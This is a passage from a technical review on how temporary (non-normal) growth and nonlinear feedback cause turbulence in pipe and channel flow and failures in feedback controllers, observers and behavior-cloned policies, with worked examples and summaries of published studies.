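A more serious difference is that in a real fluid, a streak that is perfectly uniform along the flow cannot rebuild a vortex. It can only amplify other small disturbances that vary along the flow. These grow at a rate of about Rε for a time of about R, so they grow by a factor of about e^(R²ε), which becomes large only when ε exceeds roughly 1/R². Baggett and Trefethen compared models from five research groups and found that most had an exponent of −2 if they included this restriction and −3 if they did not. For real pipes and channels, they thought a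 reasonable guess was an exponent of at least −2 but below −1.

### The threshold in a real pipe

In *Scaling of the turbulence transition threshold in a pipe* (2003), Hof, Juel and Mullin measured how strong a disturbance has to be to cause turbulence. A piston pulled water at a constant rate through a tube 15.7 meters long and 20 millimeters wide. They built the tube from 105 machined sections and aligned it with a laser. Without a deliberate disturbance, the flow stayed laminar up to a Reynolds number of 24,000.

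The experimenters injected a single pulse of water through a ring of six half-millimeter holes far downstream of the inlet and filmed whether the disturbance decayed or produced a lasting patch of turbulence. They could vary the pulse's strength and duration separately. Once the pulse disturbed a length of fluid greater than six pipe diameters, extending it further did not change the strength needed to trigger lasting turbulence.

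Near the threshold, the same nominal pulse sometimes caused turbulence and sometimes did not, so the researchers ran the experiment forty times for each data point on their stability curves and estimated a mean threshold with a narrow spread around it. From R = 2,000 to R = 18,000, the injected flow needed to cause turbulence, as a fraction of the flow in the pipe, fell in proportion to 1/R. The injections ranged from about 0.1 percent of the main flow at low R to about 0.01 percent at high R.

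This is direct evidence that a flow can be stable by the eigenvalue test and still become turbulent when a disturbance exceeds a finite threshold that shrinks as R rises. It is weaker evidence that transient growth is the cause. A disturbance of size ε has nonlinear effects of order ε², while viscosity damps it at a rate of about ε/R. The two balance when ε is about 1/R, so the threshold can scale with an exponent of −1 without transient growth. Hof and colleagues noted that the transient-growth explanation requires an exponent strictly below −1.

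### Why the measured exponents differ

Experimenters disagree on the exponent, partly because they use different definitions. In *Threshold amplitudes for transition to turbulence in a pipe*, Trefethen, Chapman and colleagues brought together theorists and two experimental groups whose published exponents ranged from about −1/4 to −3/2. The largest correction was to divide the disturbance's velocity by the flow speed, which lowers the exponent by 1. In most experiments R rises because the water moves faster, so a disturbance of fixed velocity becomes a smaller fraction of the flow speed.

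This correction also clarifies the Manchester result. Hof and colleagues needed about the same absolute injection at every flow speed, provided the pulse was long enough. The 1/R law comes from dividing that injection by the flow in the pipe, which increases with R.

Other corrections depend on how much fluid the injection disturbs. In faster flow, a pulse of a given duration spreads over a greater length, and nobody knew how deeply the injected water penetrated. Together, all the corrections changed the published values for one set of data from between −0.4 and −0.2 to between −1.8 and −1.15. Trefethen, Chapman and colleagues tentatively settled on −1.5 ± 0.3 and warned that existing pipes were too short for the theoretical mechanism behind −1.5 to develop fully.

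Later work indicates that the type of disturbance matters even under a consistent definition. In *Finite Amplitude Scaling in Transitional Pipe Flows*, Vishnu and Chola (2025) compiled earlier measurements and added simulations with random velocity disturbances at different distances from the wall.

| Disturbance | Type of study | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Injection through one or six holes | Experiments | −1 |
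| Injection with nearby suction, aligned along or across the pipe | Experiment | −1.3 |
| Injection with nearby suction, set at an angle | Experiment | −1.5 |
| Random disturbance that stops just short of the wall | Simulation | about −1.1 |
| Random disturbance that reaches the wall | Simulation | about −1.5 |

In their simulations, a disturbance that occupied roughly the outer quarter of the radius gave an exponent of about −1.5 if it reached the wall and about −1.1 if it stopped short of the wall by 0.2 percent of the radius. The disturbances that reached the wall also needed less energy to cause turbulence. The simulated pipe was only five diameters long, and the authors judged each run by its initial growth, so the exact values are somewhat uncertain. Still, the grouping matches the experiments.

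As R rises from 2,000 to 18,000, the threshold falls 9-fold with an exponent of −1 and 27-fold with −1.5. With the two-variable model's exponent of −3, it would fall 729-fold, far more than anyone has measured. The model correctly shows how growth and feedback combine, but it greatly exaggerates how quickly a real flow becomes sensitive as R increases.

### The boundary between decay and turbulence

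The boundary between laminar and turbulent flow is more complicated than a single threshold number suggests. In *Turbulence Transition and the Edge of Chaos in Pipe Flow*, Schneider, Eckhardt and Yorke mapped part of this boundary with more than 4,000 simulations. They fixed the shape of a disturbance, varied its strength, and recorded how long the flow took to return to the laminar state.

The threshold roughly followed the 1/R law, but with kinks and jumps. Between R = 3,840 and R = 3,875 it fell by 4.5 percent, about five times as much as the law predicts. A finer scan showed that the boundary is folded, so at some Reynolds numbers a stronger disturbance can decay even though a weaker one of the same shape causes turbulence.

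The researchers repeatedly chose a new pair of starting states, one just below the boundary and one just above. This let them follow a flow that, for a long time, neither decayed nor became turbulent. Different starting disturbances led to the same kind of flow, apart from its position in the pipe. It had a pair of strong vortices near one side and two fast streaks. This *edge state* corresponds to the balance point in the two-variable model, except that it keeps fluctuating chaotically.

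The weakest disturbance that causes turbulence, called the "minimal seed", is not necessarily the one with the greatest linear growth. Stanley (2014), in *The Most Minimal Seed for Transition to Turbulence in Shear Flow*, searched for it in a simplified model by optimizing over the nonlinear equations. Vishnu and Chola review similar searches in the full flow equations, which have found seeds concentrated in a small region, unlike the long vortices that grow most under the linear equations.

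### Waleffe's objection

Waleffe (1995), in *Transition in shear flows*, argued that the role of transient growth in causing turbulence is overstated. The disturbances that grow most under the linear equations are uniform along the flow, and Waleffe pointed out that all such disturbances provably decay in the end, however large they become. We therefore cannot identify the disturbances that cause turbulence by how strongly they grow. Waleffe also noted that a growing streak reduces the difference in speed between neighboring layers that drives its growth, whereas the simple models hold that difference fixed.

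Waleffe instead proposes a cycle in which weak vortices produce strong streaks, the streaks become unstable and break up into wavy motion, and nonlinear effects of the waves rebuild the vortices. On this account, turbulence exists because the cycle can sustain itself above some minimum value of the Reynolds number R, and the main task is to find such self-sustaining flows. In a four-variable model of the cycle with one choice of coefficients, steady states other than laminar flow appear at R = 98.6, while the laminar state remains stable at every R.

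Henningson replied in a published comment in 1996. Two years earlier, Henningson and Reddy had argued that transition to turbulence is impossible without linear growth. The nonlinear terms in the flow equations only move energy between parts of a disturbance, so any increase in its total energy has to come through the linear terms.

Waleffe accepted the energy balance but considered the conclusion almost uninformative. In Couette flow, some disturbance can gain energy as soon as R exceeds 20.7, but turbulence appears only near R = 350. The energy argument gives a necessary condition for turbulence but is of little use in predicting when it will occur.

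The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Waleffe also stated that if the linear equations are normal and the nonlinear terms conserve energy, no disturbance can grow at a Reynolds number where all eigenvalues are stable. When the nonlinear terms conserve energy, turbulence below the eigenvalue limit therefore requires non-normality. It also requires a nonlinear process that renews the vortices, because linear growth alone always ends. Baggett and Trefethen analyzed Waleffe's model and found the same combination of non-normal growth and quadratic feedback, with a threshold exponent of −2.

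Disagreement over exponents continued. A theoretical estimate by Chapman supports −1.5 for plane Poiseuille flow, but Waleffe objected in *On Transition Scenarios in Channel Flows* that the estimate describes when streaks become unstable and omits the feedback needed for lasting turbulence.

The linear origin of the streaks is now largely settled, according to Lozano-Durán, Constantinou and colleagues (2020) in *Cause-and-effect of linear mechanisms sustaining wall turbulence*. Engineers also use the linear equations to design controllers for channel flow. To study what happens after streaks have formed, Lozano-Durán and colleagues simulated turbulent channel flow and changed the equations to remove one linear mechanism at a time. Turbulence persisted when they suppressed exponential instabilities of the streaky flow and left only transient growth.

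This is stronger evidence than a large computed growth factor because the researchers intervened on the proposed cause. It also counts against the view that streaks must become unstable in the eigenvalue sense for the cycle to continue. However, the simulations were run at low Reynolds numbers and concerned how turbulence sustains itself, which may differ from how it begins.

### From pipes to controllers

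Temporary growth and nonlinear feedback can also combine in a controller. Suppose training leaves the controller in the example loop with a slightly curved response, which adds 0.001 times the square of the first variable to the second at each step. The linear approximation at the operating point is unchanged, so both eigenvalues are still 0.9. If the loop starts at (0, 0.5), the first variable rises to about 4.4 and the loop returns to rest, but if it starts at (0, 0.6), the first variable passes 5 at step 9 and keeps growing.

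When the first variable has value x, the curved response acts like a stray gain of 0.001x. The limit is near 5 because the stray gain there reaches 0.005, the gain error that destabilizes the example loop. By then, temporary growth has carried the state to a region where the loop no longer brings it back. Without the coupling of 2, the second variable never affects the first, and the loop recovers from every starting deviation of the form (0, v).

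Doubling the coupling to 4 roughly doubles the peak gain but reduces the largest safe deviation to a quarter, from about 0.55 to 0.14. As in the fluid model, the safe range shrinks faster than the linear amplification increases. The direction of the disturbance also matters, since the loop with its original coupling recovers from (0, −0.6).

One method for estimating how large a disturbance is safe may transfer directly to learned controllers because it came from control engineering. The *small-gain theorem* guarantees that a feedback loop is stable if the product of the gains around it is less than 1. In *Stability analysis of transitional flows based on disturbance magnitude*, Frank-Shapir and Gluzman (2025) treat the nonlinear part of the flow equations as a feedback whose gain grows with the disturbance, and calculate a disturbance size below which the flow is guaranteed to be stable.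 The less their model assumes about the nonlinear part, the lower and more cautious this limit becomes. For a learned controller, engineers would first need a reliable bound on the nonlinear part of the whole loop, which is hard to obtain from samples.

The argument that non-normality is necessary does not apply to controllers, because it relies on nonlinear terms that conserve energy. A controller's motors can add energy, and its nonlinear response can amplify a disturbance directly. A controller whose linear approximation is normal can therefore still fail after a large enough push.

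Turbulence in everyday pipes also differs from a rare failure because nearly every starting state well above R = 2,000 leads to it. Ordinary pumps, bends and rough walls supply more than enough disturbance. The pipe in Manchester at R = 18,000 is a better comparison for a controller that seems reliable. It showed no sign of trouble when undisturbed, but a pulse of about 0.01 percent of the flow was enough to make it turbulent.

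## Control theory: what feedback can and cannot remove

Feedback can create temporary growth as well as reduce it. Engineers often design a feedback loop by choosing its eigenvalues, which determine how fast disturbances eventually die out. Choosing eigenvalues for faster decay can make disturbances grow larger first, an effect control engineers call *peaking*.

### Faster decay, larger excursions

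Consider a cart that rolls without friction and whose acceleration u the controller sets directly. Engineers call this system a double integrator, because integrating the acceleration twice gives the position. With position x and velocity v, the rule

u = −a²x − 2av

gives the closed loop two eigenvalues equal to −a. If the cart starts at rest at position 1, its motion is

x(t) = (1 + at)e^(−at)

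v(t) = −a²t e^(−at)

The position falls smoothly to 0 and never exceeds 1. The speed rises to a/e at time 1/a and then falls. Raising a from 10 to 100 makes the return ten times faster and the peak speed ten times higher. No choice of gains can give a fast return without a high peak speed, because a cart that covers most of a distance of 1 in a time of about 1/a has to reach a speed of about a.

A high speed does no harm if nothing depends on it. Suppose, however, that the velocity also drives a second system:

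z′ = −½(1 + v)z³

While the cart is at rest, z decays toward zero from any start. But v is negative during the return, and once it drops below −1, z grows instead. The exact solution is

1/z(t)² = 1/z(0)² + t + x(t) − 1

so z reaches infinity if the right-hand side falls to zero.

| a | Time until position falls to 0.01 | Peak speed | Result from z(0) = 2 | Positive starts from which z recovers |
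|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 0.37 | decays | all |
| 10 | 0.66 | 3.7 | infinite at t = 0.13 | below 1.39 |
| 100 | 0.066 | 37 | infinite at t = 0.0099 | below 1.04 |

All three carts pass the eigenvalue test, but the two with the more negative eigenvalues cause the failure. Starting from z(0) = 2, the second system escapes once a exceeds about 5.4.

Sussmann and Kokotović analyzed this phenomenon in *The peaking phenomenon and the global stabilization of nonlinear systems* (1991). Kozyakin and Pokrovskii, in *Estimates of Amplitudes of Transient Regimes in Quasi-Controllable Discrete Systems* (2009), review a longer literature on overshoot that grows as designers demand more stability. They also give a simple discrete-time example. The uncontrolled matrix has rows (a, ε) and (ε, a), and the controller observes only the first variable. With a = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the matrix is symmetric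 and therefore normal, its eigenvalues are 0.51 and 0.49, and no disturbance ever grows. Judged by eigenvalues, the best feedback makes both of them zero, so every disturbance vanishes after two steps. But the disturbance (1, 0) grows to a length of about 25 in the first step. The feedback causes all of this growth, because it needs a very large gain to control two weakly coupled variables.

Faster decay doesn't always increase temporary growth. If the controller in the example loop subtracted 1.1 times the second variable instead of a fifth of it, the closed-loop matrix would have rows (0.9, 2) and (0, 0), and the peak gain would fall from 7.8 to 2.2. Here the controller acts directly on the variable that feeds the growth, so a stronger response cuts the growth short. In reinforcement learning, a reward for returning quickly to the operating point might reduce temporary growth or increase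 it, depending on the system. This is an inference from these linear examples, which do not involve trained policies.

### Growth that no controller can prevent

The lowest peak gain that any controller can achieve in the example loop is 2.2 if it acts only on the second variable. Whatever the controller does, the first variable after one step equals 0.9 times its old value plus twice the old value of the second variable. A starting state of length 1 in the direction (0.41, 0.91) therefore always gives a first variable of 2.19 after one step.

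A delay in the controller's response raises this minimum. Until the controller responds to the disturbance (0, 1), the second variable grows by 10 percent a step, as it does without control, and keeps adding to the first.

| Delay before the controller responds | Lowest possible peak of the first variable |
|---|---|
| none | 2.0 |
| 1 step | 4.0 |
| 2 steps | 6.0 |
| 3 steps | 8.1 |

If the failure limit is 5 and the delay is two steps, no tuning or training of the controller can prevent failure after this disturbance.

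Hemati and Yao (2017), in *Performance limitations of observer-based feedback for transient energy growth suppression*, proved a related limit for one of the most common types of controller. Sensors rarely measure the whole state, so engineers often add an *observer*, a program that runs a model of the system and continually corrects it with the measurements. The controller then acts on the observer's estimate x̂ instead of the true state x. In continuous time, the system and its measurement y are

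x′ = Ax + Bu, y = Cx

and the observer and the controller are

x̂′ = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂), u = −Kx̂

The *separation principle* lets engineers choose the controller gains K and the observer gains L separately, because the combination is stable if each choice is stable on its own. But the principle does not limit temporary growth. Hemati and Yao showed that if some disturbance grows at first in the uncontrolled system, then for every choice of K and L, some disturbance also grows at first in the closed loop.

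The proof is short:

1. A state w grows at first if wᵀ(A + Aᵀ)w is positive. Suppose the uncontrolled system has such a state.
2. The combined state (x, x̂) has a closed-loop matrix M with rows (A, −BK) and (LC, A − BK − LC). The uncontrolled matrix A is its top-left block, so A + Aᵀ is the top-left block of M + Mᵀ.
3. For the combined state (w, 0), the test in step 1 therefore gives the same positive number, and that state grows at first.

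Physically, the starting state (w, 0) means that a gust has just pushed the system but the estimate is still zero, so the controller applies no action. For an instant, the system moves exactly as it would without control. Better sensors or actuators change B and C but not the block A.

The theorem establishes that some growth occurs but not how much, and Hemati and Yao's example shows that it can be large. Their system matrix has rows (−1/R, 0) and (1, −2/R), the controller acts on the first variable, and the sensor measures the second. At R = 3, the energy of an uncontrolled disturbance never rises by more than about 2 percent. A *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR), which minimizes a weighted total of squared deviations and control effort, removes this growth if it has access to the full state. When the same gains acted on an observer's estimate, the energy rose about 30-fold in the worst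 case, although Hemati and Yao had tuned the observer to limit the growth. That worst case includes a badly wrong initial estimate, whereas a full-state controller needs no estimate.

A much simpler rule, u = −y, prevents all growth in this system for every R. It keeps the first variable's effect on the second and adds an equal and opposite effect of the second on the first. These effects cancel in A + Aᵀ, so the coupling can only transfer energy between the variables.

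The theorem does not apply to this rule because the rule acts immediately on the measurement. Hemati and Yao extended their result to every stabilizing linear controller that responds to measurements only through its internal memory. Immediate action is necessary to remove all growth, but it isn't always sufficient. Memory cannot replace it, because Whidborne and McKernan had earlier proved that a linear controller with memory can remove all growth only if some memoryless linear rule can do so with the same measurements.

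### Policies with memory and fast observers

Some learned policies, such as recurrent networks, carry an internal state from step to step. The limit does not apply to them if the latest observation also affects the current action directly. It should apply to a policy that acts only on a memory of earlier observations, or one that commits to several actions in advance. This extension to learned policies is an inference, since Hemati and Yao considered only linear controllers. But the essential step in the argument does not require the controller to be linear. If a disturbance arrives while the action cannot respond to it, the system initially moves as it would without feedback.

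A disturbance can grow before feedback responds, and the length of this lag determines whether the growth matters. In the continuous-time system with rows (−1, 10) and (0, −2), a disturbance can grow by at most 3.6 percent during a lag of 0.01 time units, which is harmless in most applications. A lag of 0.7 time units is long enough for a disturbance to reach the peak of 2.56 times its initial size.

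Making an observer faster reduces its lag but can also cause peaking in its estimate. Suppose an observer with both eigenvalues at −a estimates the cart's velocity from its measured position. An initial error of 1 in the position estimate then causes a velocity error that peaks at a/e, the same formula as for the cart's speed. Maggiore and Passino's *Output Feedback Control for Stabilizable and Incompletely Observable Nonlinear Systems* derives a general bound for fast observers of systems with n variables. As a design parameter ρ decreases, the error decays faster, at a rate of roughly 1/ρ, but the bound on its initial size grows as 1/ρ^(n−1). For n = 3, making the observer ten times faster raises that part of the bound a hundredfold.

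Engineers have two established remedies for a brief peak in the state estimate. Many designs limit the size of the control action, so the peak cannot drive the system very far. Maggiore and Passino instead remove the peak by moving the estimate back whenever it leaves the region where the true state can be. A learned policy with bounded actions already has the first protection, but the bound may leave it too weak to recover from a large disturbance.

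Peaking also occurs in controllers that adjust their own gains during operation. *On Adaptive Control with Closed-loop Reference Models* (Gibson, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2013) studies a controller that makes a system follow a reference model, while a feedback gain ℓ pulls the model toward the system's actual behavior. A larger ℓ reduces the tracking error but can pull the reference model away from the intended path. The paper's first bound on this deviation grows with the square root of ℓ, so a hundredfold increase in ℓ raises the bound about tenfold. With a tighter analysis and suitably chosen gains, the bound no longer grows with ℓ.

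### Controllers for channel flow

Flow between two plates is a demanding test of feedback control because its linear dynamics amplify vortices into strong streaks and the controller can act only at the walls. Martinelli, Quadrio and colleagues (2011), in *Linear feedback control of transient energy growth and control performance limitations*, gave the controller complete information about the flow and let it blow or suck fluid through both walls in any direction.

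Even so, no linear controller could remove all growth, though a nonlinear one might do better. As in the example loop, a full-state controller can prevent growth entirely only if the part of the system it cannot push on would not grow by itself. Martinelli and colleagues checked this condition numerically over a range of Reynolds numbers and disturbance wavelengths, and it failed wherever the uncontrolled flow allowed growth. The only other way would be to have as many independent actuators as the flow has variables, which is impossible with actuators at the walls.

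They therefore designed controllers to reduce the growth instead. They look for a weighted measure of a disturbance's length that always shrinks in the closed loop. The states of equal weighted length form an ellipsoid, and a disturbance that starts inside it can never leave. If the ellipsoid is nearly a sphere, the ordinary length can't grow much. They choose the gains that make the ellipsoid as round as possible while limiting the control effort.

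At R = 2,000, the controllers greatly reduced the maximum energy growth. Without control, the maximum is about 67-fold for oblique waves, which run at an angle to the flow, and about 780-fold for streamwise vortices. Martinelli and colleagues then simulated the full nonlinear flow to find the smallest initial energy that led to turbulence.

| Direction of wall motion | Oblique waves: largest energy growth | Oblique waves: threshold energy multiplied by | Vortices: largest energy growth | Vortices: threshold energy multiplied by |
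|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the flow | 33 | 4.1 | 636 | 1.3 |
| Through the wall | 12 | 12.7 | 129 | 7.5 |
| Along the wall, across the flow | 33 | 4.1 | 86 | 6.0 |

Controllers that target transient growth can therefore make it harder for a disturbance to trigger turbulence. This is good evidence that the growth matters, although the controllers also change other features of the flow. The gain in safety is smaller when measured by amplitude, since a 12.7-fold increase in threshold energy is a 3.6-fold increase in velocity. Just below the threshold, blowing and suction through the wall needed less than 0.2 percent of the energy that would have been lost to turbulent friction.

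The vortex results also show that less growth does not always mean a higher threshold. Motion across the flow reduced growth more than motion through the wall did, but it raised the threshold less.

*Feedback control for transition suppression in direct numerical simulations of channel flow* (Sun and Hemati, 2019) shows why a controller can reduce energy growth without making turbulence harder to trigger. In the linear equations, an LQR controller with full information about a flow at R = 3,000 reduced the largest energy growth by about 80 percent for three types of disturbance. In the nonlinear simulations, it raised the threshold energy, the disturbance energy needed to trigger turbulence, about tenfold for oblique waves and for waves traveling along the flow. It did not raise the threshold for streamwise vortices. The controller weakened the large vortices, but its forceful blowing and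 suction created small new ones near the walls. These produced layers of strong shear, which became unstable and led to turbulence by a different route.

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing transient energy growth in a channel flow using static output feedback*, found that full-state LQR control can make a flow turbulent when it would have stayed laminar without control. This happened at an initial vortex energy of 0.00005. The controller had almost no penalty on control effort, and Yao and colleagues expect that a gentler version would reduce growth less but avoid this problem.

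They compared it with memoryless controllers, which multiply current wall measurements by fixed gains and so satisfy the necessary condition in Hemati and Yao's theorem. Using only measurements of friction at the walls, one such controller halved the largest energy growth of vortices and delayed turbulence. The results for waves traveling along the flow were more striking:

| Controller | Information available | Reduction in largest energy growth | Threshold energy |
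|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 0.0001 |
| Full-state LQR | entire flow | 76% | 0.001 |
| Memoryless | wall friction and pressure | 41% | 0.001 |
| Memoryless | wall friction, its gradient, and pressure | 54% | 0.01 |

The thresholds are approximate because the simulations used widely spaced starting energies. Even so, the controller with the highest threshold reduced growth by less than the full-state controller did, so someone choosing by peak gain alone would pick the wrong one. Adding sensors helped in this test but did not make the controller reliable in others. With the extra friction measurements, a controller designed for one wavelength made the flow unstable to waves less than half as long.

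The full-state controller had a similar weakness with vortices. When designed for vortices of one width, it made the flow unstable to vortices 20 percent narrower, whereas the memoryless controller remained stable. This suggests testing learned controllers on disturbances of other shapes, as well as on larger versions of the training disturbances.

### Designing for a low Kreiss constant

Designers can also aim at the Kreiss constant, the lower bound on peak gain that comes from pseudospectra. Apkarian and Noll made this practical by rewriting it as a standard problem in control engineering. In continuous time, the constant is the largest value of x‖((x + iy)I − A)^(−1)‖ over all positive x and all real y. Writing ω for y/x turns this expression into

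‖((1 + iω)I − A/x)^(−1)‖

For a fixed x, this is the steady response of a loop with matrix A/x − I to a force that vibrates at frequency ω. Replacing 1/x with (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) maps the infinite range of x to δ between −1 and 1. The Kreiss constant is then the largest such response of a loop with one uncertain number, δ, and engineers already have software for such problems.

The design procedure alternates between improving the controller and looking for the conditions under which it performs worst:

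1. Find the controller with the smallest worst response over a short list of values of δ, which at first contains only 0.
2. Search the whole range for the δ at which this controller becomes unstable or responds most strongly, and add it to the list.
3. Repeat until the search finds nothing appreciably worse than the values already on the list.
4. Check the final Kreiss constant with a slower, exact calculation.

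The design problem is NP-hard, so the procedure may miss the best controller. Apkarian and Noll ran it from ten starting points and kept the best result. They also had to restrict the closed-loop eigenvalues, because optimizing performance alone tends to produce unacceptably high gains.

Their main example has seven variables, four actuators and one sensor. Without control, its peak gain is about 680. An earlier method based on ellipsoids had brought this down to 109 with a controller that had 25 internal variables. Apkarian and Noll allowed only three internal variables and compared four design targets:

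| Quantity that the design minimizes | Peak gain | Kreiss constant | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreiss constant | 42.8 | 10.9 | 32 |
| Difference from a well-behaved normal system | 44.4 | 23.5 | 1.7 |
| Total energy of the response | 57.1 | 24.8 | 4.7 |
| Initial growth rate (logarithmic norm) | 1,208 | 349.6 | 1.3 |

Minimizing the initial growth rate made the peak nearly twice as high as with no control. Minimizing the Kreiss constant gave only a slightly lower peak in this case than imitating a normal system, and it took about twenty times as much computing time.

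Apkarian and Noll also applied their method to the two-variable model of vortices and streaks at R = 25, with one sensor for the streak and one actuator that pushes on both variables. The controller lowered the Kreiss constant from 4.36 to almost 1, and every vortex they tried decayed steadily, including one of size 0.01, about 24 times the threshold without control. It has internal memory, but it also responds immediately to the streak. That immediate response is enough to prevent initial growth, so this is consistent with Hemati and Yao's limit.

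Apkarian and Noll (2023), in *Minimizing transients via the Kreiss system norm*, extended the method to the gain from chosen inputs to chosen outputs. They tested it on the Lorenz system, a standard three-variable example of chaos:

x₁′ = 10(x₂ − x₁)

x₂′ = 28x₁ − x₂ − x₁x₃

x₃′ = −x₃ + x₁x₂

One of their controllers measures only x₁ and adds −34.7x₁ to the second equation, which changes the coefficient 28 to −6.7. The linear part then shrinks every state from the first instant. As in the fluid equations, the nonlinear terms add no energy (−x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ = 0), so the state returns to rest from every starting point.

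The main obstacle is the number of variables in the system. For a set of standard test matrices in continuous time, the faster method in the 2019 paper and the exact check each took 2 seconds with 10 variables. With 50 variables, the faster method took 22 seconds and the exact check took more than eight hours. The exact check was impractical with 100. The faster method works for systems of up to several hundred variables, but Apkarian and Noll leave realistic fluid flows to future work. Learned controllers add a further difficulty because even a small neural network can have thousands of settings to adjust, while the controller in the seven-variable example had only 28.

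## Learning theory: how small errors in a copied policy grow

A designer who knows a loop's matrix can calculate its peak gain, but a program that learns by imitation usually has only recordings of the states an expert visited and the action taken in each. The simplest method, *behavior cloning*, fits a policy to these state-action pairs by supervised learning. The fit is never perfect, and each slightly wrong action changes the next state, where the copy may be wrong again. *Compounding error* is the growth of these small errors into large departures from the expert's path.

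### Error on the expert's data and error in execution

The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in a run. The error on the expert's data is the typical difference between the copy's actions and the expert's in the states the expert visited, added up over the H steps. Engineers can estimate it from recordings kept out of training, and they call this estimate the validation loss. The error in execution is how much worse the copy performs than the expert when the copy runs the system itself, in the states its own actions lead to.

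*Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) traces the theory to Ross and Bagnell, who showed that a copied policy's expected loss can grow with the square of the horizon H, the number of steps in the task. Suppose the copy picks a wrong action with probability p at each step, and a single mistake can spoil all the remaining steps. The expected loss is then at most about pH². With p = 0.001 and H = 100, this bound equals the loss from 10 bad steps.

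The argument works for chess moves or words, where a copy can match the expert exactly. A copied motor torque is practically never exactly right, so p is effectively 1 and the bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a program can learn a gradually varying function to within about 1/n from n noise-free samples, but in the worst case it almost never gets the exact value at a new point. For continuous actions, we need to know how the size of an error changes as it passes through the feedback loop.

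### (C, ρ) stability

Take two runs of the same system that differ in their starting states and inputs. The system is *(C, ρ)-stable*, for some C of at least 1 and some ρ below 1, if the distance between the runs always satisfies

‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ Cρ^t ‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + Σ Cρ^(t−k) ‖u(k) − u′(k)‖

where the sum runs over the steps k from 1 to t. C bounds the temporary growth of a difference, and ρ bounds the rate at which it later decays. For a linear loop, the condition is ‖A^k‖ ≤ Cρ^k for every k, so C can never be smaller than the peak gain.

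If the inputs differ by at most δ at every step, the sum is at most Cδ(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = δC/(1 − ρ). A persistent action error of size δ can therefore push the state no further than this. In the example loop, ρ must be larger than the spectral radius of 0.9, because no finite C works for 0.9 itself. Setting ρ = 0.95 makes C/(1 − ρ) nearly as small as possible.

| | Example loop | Uncoupled loop |
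|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| ρ | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| C | 15.1 | 1 |
| C/(1 − ρ) | 302 | 10 |
| Final deviation if the action on the second variable is always off by 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

The same action error causes a deviation 20 times larger in the example loop. The bound of 302 × 0.01, or about 3, is not far above the actual deviation.

Simchowitz and colleagues derive a similar bound for whole runs. If the copy's own loop is (C, ρ)-stable, the error in execution is at most C/(1 − ρ) × (2 + L) times the error on the expert's data, where L limits how sharply the copy's action changes with the state. C, ρ and L all depend on the copy, so two copies that fit the data equally well can have very different bounds.

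For instance, suppose two copies of the controller in the example loop each add a small error to the expert's output, equal to +0.004 times the first variable in one copy and −0.004 times it in the other. The two copies differ from the expert by the same amount in every state. Both loops are stable, with peak gains of about 9 and 7, respectively. But a constant push of 0.001 on the second variable moves the first variable by 1.0 under the +0.004 copy and by 0.11 under the other. Most of this difference arises because disturbances decay more slowly in the +0.004 loop, which has a spectral radius of 0.989, compared with 0.904 for the other.

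Simchowitz and colleagues also adapt a bound from earlier work by Pfrommer and colleagues. The copy stays within a distance r of the expert's path if its action error is below r(1 − ρ)/C at every state within that distance, where C and ρ are the constants of the expert's loop. For a distance of 1, this allows an action error of up to 0.1 in the uncoupled loop but only 0.0033 in the example loop. The condition must also hold at states near the path, but the recordings contain only states on it.

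### The 2025 lower bound

Simchowitz and colleagues asked whether a good fit on the expert's path can be enough when everything else is favorable. They assume a deterministic expert whose action varies smoothly with the state. The system is also smooth, and it is (C, ρ)-stable both under the expert's control and with no control, so a policy that does nothing would be safe. The learning program receives n recorded runs but does not know the system's equations and cannot try actions itself.

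The main theorem concerns *simple* policies. The action of a simple policy depends only on the current state, its average varies smoothly with that state, and any random noise added to it has the same distribution in every state. An ordinary neural network trained to minimize squared error is usually simple in this sense.

The theorem constructs a family of such imitation problems. A suitable program can reduce the error on the expert's data to about ε = n^(−s/k), where s and k describe the smoothness and the number of inputs of the function it has to learn. But for every program that returns simple policies, at least one problem in the family leads to an error in execution of at least

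c × min(1.05^H ε, 1/(ML²))

Here c is a constant, L limits the slope of the policy's average action, and M limits how quickly that slope changes. The factor 1.05^H is about 11 at H = 50 and 17,000 at H = 200. A companion theorem shows that errors of this size occur with at least a fixed probability, so they are not confined to rare runs.

The result depends only on the form of the finished policy, so it covers behavior cloning, methods that infer the expert's goals, and reinforcement learning from recorded data, even if the program knows the cost function. But it describes the worst case and does not imply that typical robots behave this way. A program that knew the system's equations could also, in principle, avoid the difficulty by rejecting every policy that makes the loop unstable.

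### Two systems with identical demonstrations

At the center of the proof is a pair of two-variable linear systems with an adjustable parameter μ. In both, the action adds directly to the next state. For μ = 0.5 they are:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix without control | (1.5, 0.75), (−0.75, 0) | (−0.875, 0.75), (0, 0) |
| Eigenvalues without control | 0.75 and 0.75 | −0.875 and 0 |
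| Expert's gains | (−1.5, −0.75), (0.75, 0) | (0.875, −0.75), (0, 0) |
| Matrix with the expert | all zeros | all zeros |

Both systems are stable without control, and each expert brings its own system to rest in a single step. The copy fails for the following reason:

1. Every demonstration starts at a state of the form (0, v). Both systems would carry it to (0.75v, 0), and both experts apply the action (−0.75v, 0), which brings the state to zero. The recordings are identical.
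2. Any linear policy that matches them has gains with rows (a, −0.75) and (b, 0). The data do not determine a or b.
3. With this policy, each step multiplies the first variable by 1.5 + a in system 1 and by a − 0.875 in system 2.
4. These factors differ by 2.375, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1. Whatever a is, at least one system is unstable.

Simchowitz and colleagues give a lower bound of (1 + μ/4)^H on the growth. For μ = 0.5, this is 1.125^H, or about 360 at H = 50. The best compromise in this case, a = −0.3125, gives 1.1875^H, or about 5,400 at H = 50. Copying the wrong expert exactly would be much worse, with growth by a factor of 2.375 per step.

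With noise-free recordings, a program could copy these linear experts exactly along the demonstrated direction, and the first variable would stay at zero. The full construction therefore adds a separate region, where half of the runs start and the expert's action depends on an unknown nonlinear function. An error of about ε in copying this function leaves the first variable slightly off zero when the state enters the linear region. The expert always enters that region with the first variable at zero, so no recording shows the correct response to a nonzero value.

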